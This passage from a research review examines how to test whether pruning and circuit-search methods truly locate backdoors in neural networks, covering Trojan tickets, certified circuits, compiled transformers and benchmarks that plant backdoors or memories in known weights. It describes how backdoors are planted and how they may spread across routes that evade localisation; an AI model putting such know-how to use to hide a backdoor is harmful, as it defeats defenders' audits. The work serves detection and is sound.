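| 410 million | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.02 | 0.999 |
| 1 billion | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.05 | 1.004 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.01 | 1.017 |

The circuits agreed far more than expected by chance, but in the largest model only about a quarter of the connections appeared in all three runs. This did not affect how well the circuits worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that when a model has several usable routes, a search that deletes connections one by one keeps only some of them, and small differences in the prompts can change which ones. They conclude that a difference in structure does not by itself show a difference in mechanism.

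In the four larger models, connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt recovered nearly all of the accuracy of the full circuits. Requiring connections to appear for all five was too strict and left only 14% of the accuracy in the largest model. Someone who repeats a backdoor search should therefore keep the weights found in a majority of the masks, since the weights common to every mask may not work by themselves.

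Equal accuracy might also mean that the tests were not sensitive enough to detect different mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall one from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, deletions confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The search then returned circuits whose index was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the tests can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. The researchers note that this control doesn't check whether the search recovers connections planted in advance.

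### What disagreement means for a backdoor

Suppose two learned masks on the same backdoored network barely overlap, and each has an ASR of 95%. If the backdoor has a single location, at most one mask can contain all of it. But the network may have two working routes, as some image networks seem to have a second route left after a defence deletes the first. Each mask could then contain part of the mechanism. Or pruning could have created a detector in each mask that the dense network never uses.

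Deleting the masks from the dense network can narrow this down. If deleting either mask alone leaves the ASR high but deleting both brings it to chance, while clean accuracy holds, the dense network probably has two routes. If deleting both leaves the ASR high, the network has at least one other route that works without them. Deleting both masks removes twice as many weights, so the control has to be a random set twice as large.

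Chen and colleagues obtained winning Trojan tickets, which are sparse networks that respond to the trigger, with iterative pruning, one-shot pruning and SNIP. A high attack success rate doesn't show whether the three methods kept the same weights. Comparing the weights would take little compute if all three methods started from the same dense network. If SNIP were applied before training, they would have to start from the same random weights instead. An overlap of twenty weights would be hard to explain unless the methods were responding to the same feature of the network. An overlap of one or two would suggest that retraining created a separate detector for each method, or that the network has more than one.

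### Stability with a guarantee

Instead of measuring instability afterwards, a search can discard whatever is unstable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run any existing search 1,000 times, each time dropping every example with a fixed probability *p*. They keep a component if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it out as undecided. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or swapped up to

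*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down,

examples in the dataset. For images they usually set *p* to 0.6 and *τ* to 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. Raising *p* to 0.99 gives a guarantee for 59 changes, but then the search has to work on about 1% of the data each time. With the 500 poisoned images of Chen and colleagues, that would leave five.

The guarantee would be easy to obtain for a backdoor with a fixed patch, because every triggered image contains the same patch and replacing a few images hardly changes the search's input. The starting scores, the penalty and the pruning schedule probably matter more, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

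Anani and colleagues tested circuits in a ResNet-101 that were each meant to recognise a single ImageNet class. They report that certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy using about a third of the network's components, while uncertified ones reached 83% using 70% of them. The full network scored 78%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits scored 94%, so the circuits clearly aren't computing what the full network computes on those photographs.

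How the circuits are scored may explain some of this gap. Anani and colleagues test each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a pruned network that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A Trojan ticket's ASR has the same weakness. Anani and colleagues also inspected individual neurons, which gives better evidence that certification removes something irrelevant. For the class "digital watch", the stable neurons responded to dials and watch faces, while many of the undecided neurons responded to hands and wrists.

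A search that creates a backdoor can also produce similar masks on every run. If the easiest way to raise the ASR is to keep the final-layer weights that favour the target class, every run will keep them, and the masks will agree for a reason unrelated to the trigger. Agreement is evidence for localization only if repeated searches on a clean twin of the network agree less. Even then, the agreement might come from a dormant route that the poisoning left behind.

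### Networks built around a known circuit

The tests so far compare a search with itself or with another search. A stronger test uses a network whose mechanism the researcher knows. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that translates short, readable programs into transformers, the kind of network that language models use. Because the program determines the weights, the researcher knows which components carry out each step.

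The search method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) passed this test on four compiled transformers, which respectively reversed a list, sorted a list, sorted a list by how often each item occurred, and counted how often an item had appeared so far. It scored a perfect 1.0 on a measure of how often a true circuit component ranks above a false one. However, each of these networks does only one task, so the search didn't have to separate the circuit from other abilities. In a backdoored classifier it would have to, because the classifier also recognises ordinary images.

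*InterpBench* (2024) describes another weakness of compiled networks. Their weights look nothing like those of trained networks, so a search tuned on them might fail on ordinary models. The paper instead proposes training transformers to implement a known circuit, which gives them weights and activity much closer to those of naturally trained models.

Training a network to follow a chosen circuit often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to this benchmark. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and another took too long to compile, leaving eight. The circuits for those eight may have been the easiest to train in, and perhaps also the easiest to find.

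### Information injected into chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia built two benchmarks for methods that locate memorised text in language models. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), the injection benchmark fine-tunes a small set of weights until the model has memorised a sequence, so the researcher knows which weights learned it. The deletion benchmark takes a sequence memorised in ordinary training, removes the neurons that a method identifies, and measures how much of the sequence the model forgets.

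Two of the methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, were based on pruning. Hard Concrete learns a mask, much as the backdoor searches do. It selected fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, and removing them lowered memorisation accuracy by 60%. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that methods that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the other. This suggests that success at finding a planted location carries over, at least partly, to text that the model learned naturally.

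The same survey reports, however, that no method in the deletion benchmark could erase the target sequence without also harming other memorised sequences, so the neurons the methods found were not specific to the target. A mask can thus include the right neurons and still be a poor description of where one memory is stored.

Whole neurons are a coarse unit for a backdoor mask, which selects individual weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information at the level of individual weights. They divided 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset, with personal details such as phone numbers and birth cities, into six groups. Each group was assigned its own random 5% of the weights in most layers of a language model. Training text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Ordinary text could change all the weights,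 which kept the models fluent.

Boglioni and colleagues used the resulting models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, to test unlearning methods, which try to remove specific information. Existing methods often stopped the models from revealing the details but were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface under attack. When the researchers directed a simple method to the correct weights, it removed the information and the removal held up. This directly shows that locating the right weights matters. Judging the existing methods by how well they locate weights is harsh, though, since some of them adjust the whole network without trying to locate anything.

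Boglioni and colleagues also explain why such a test needs a planted answer. If a researcher uses one attribution method to decide where a memory is stored and then grades other methods against it, the grades measure only agreement with the first method. The same problem would arise if someone treated a winning Trojan ticket as a backdoor's true location and scored other searches against it.

### A backdoor confined to known weights

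The corresponding test for backdoors would start with a clean ResNet-20:

1. Choose 1,000 of its weights and record their positions and values.
2. Train on poisoned images, allowing only those 1,000 weights to change, until the ASR is high and clean accuracy has recovered.
3. Run the pruning search without giving it the positions.
4. Count how many of the kept weights are among the 1,000.

Everything else has to stay frozen, including the running averages that batch normalisation layers update during training. Restoring the 1,000 recorded values then recovers the clean network exactly, so the researcher knows that the backdoored and clean networks differ only in those weights. Researchers don't know this at the start of an experiment on an ordinary poisoned network.

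A random mask of 135 weights would include 0.5 planted weights on average. Even a perfect search would include fewer than 135, because the mask must also keep other weights that the planted ones depend on. The planted weights might use an edge detector that the clean network already had, and the signal needs a path from the image to the output. The researcher can estimate the highest realistic overlap by finding how many other weights must stay for the planted ones to produce the backdoor in a pruned network.

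This test would help most with iterative magnitude pruning. If the loop retrains on poisoned images and produces a ticket with a high ASR whose weights lie mostly outside the planted set, the loop has trained the backdoor into new weights. If they lie mostly inside the set, retraining has preserved the original location. The ticket's ASR alone can't distinguish these two cases.

Magnitude pruning might pass a planted-backdoor test only because the planted weights are large. A backdoor confined to 1,000 weights needs large changes to each of them. If the same total squared change were spread over all 270,000 weights, each would change about a sixteenth as much. The planted weights could therefore be among the largest in the network, and pruning by size would find them regardless of their connection to the trigger. Boglioni and colleagues checked for a similar giveaway by training a classifier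 to detect shifts in the weights, and it did little better than guessing. A planted-backdoor test needs the same check, or a penalty during training that keeps the planted weights at ordinary sizes.

Backdoors added through adapters come close to this design, because adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged. Masiak and colleagues searched only within the adapters, so their search could not look in the wrong part of the model. Extending the search to the original weights would show whether it can tell them apart from the adapters.

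### From planted backdoors to learned ones

Success in a planted test may not carry over to a backdoor that a network learned from poisoned data. Ordinary training can change every weight, and nothing in it keeps the trigger detector compact. The language trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced, for example, passes through many attention heads that each have a small effect. A search that recovers 1,000 planted weights could fail on a backdoor like that because no small set of weights contains it.

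A search's failure to find a planted location is easier to generalise from than its success, but there are exceptions. *LACUNA* scatters its planted weights at random, while natural training may concentrate a behaviour in a few neurons. A search for whole neurons could therefore miss the scattered weights and still find a natural backdoor. Planting the backdoor in whole filters in some networks and in scattered weights in others would show which kind of location a search can find.

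Researchers can also narrow the gap between planted and learned backdoors by planting the same backdoor in 1,000 weights, then 10,000, then 100,000 and finally all 270,000, and running the same search each time. If the share of planted weights among those the search keeps falls to chance as the planted set grows, the search depends on the backdoor being compact. At the last step, training can change every weight, so there is no longer a smaller planted set to check the search against. Researchers can still test the search by restoring the kept weights, and then a matched random set, to their values in the clean starting network.
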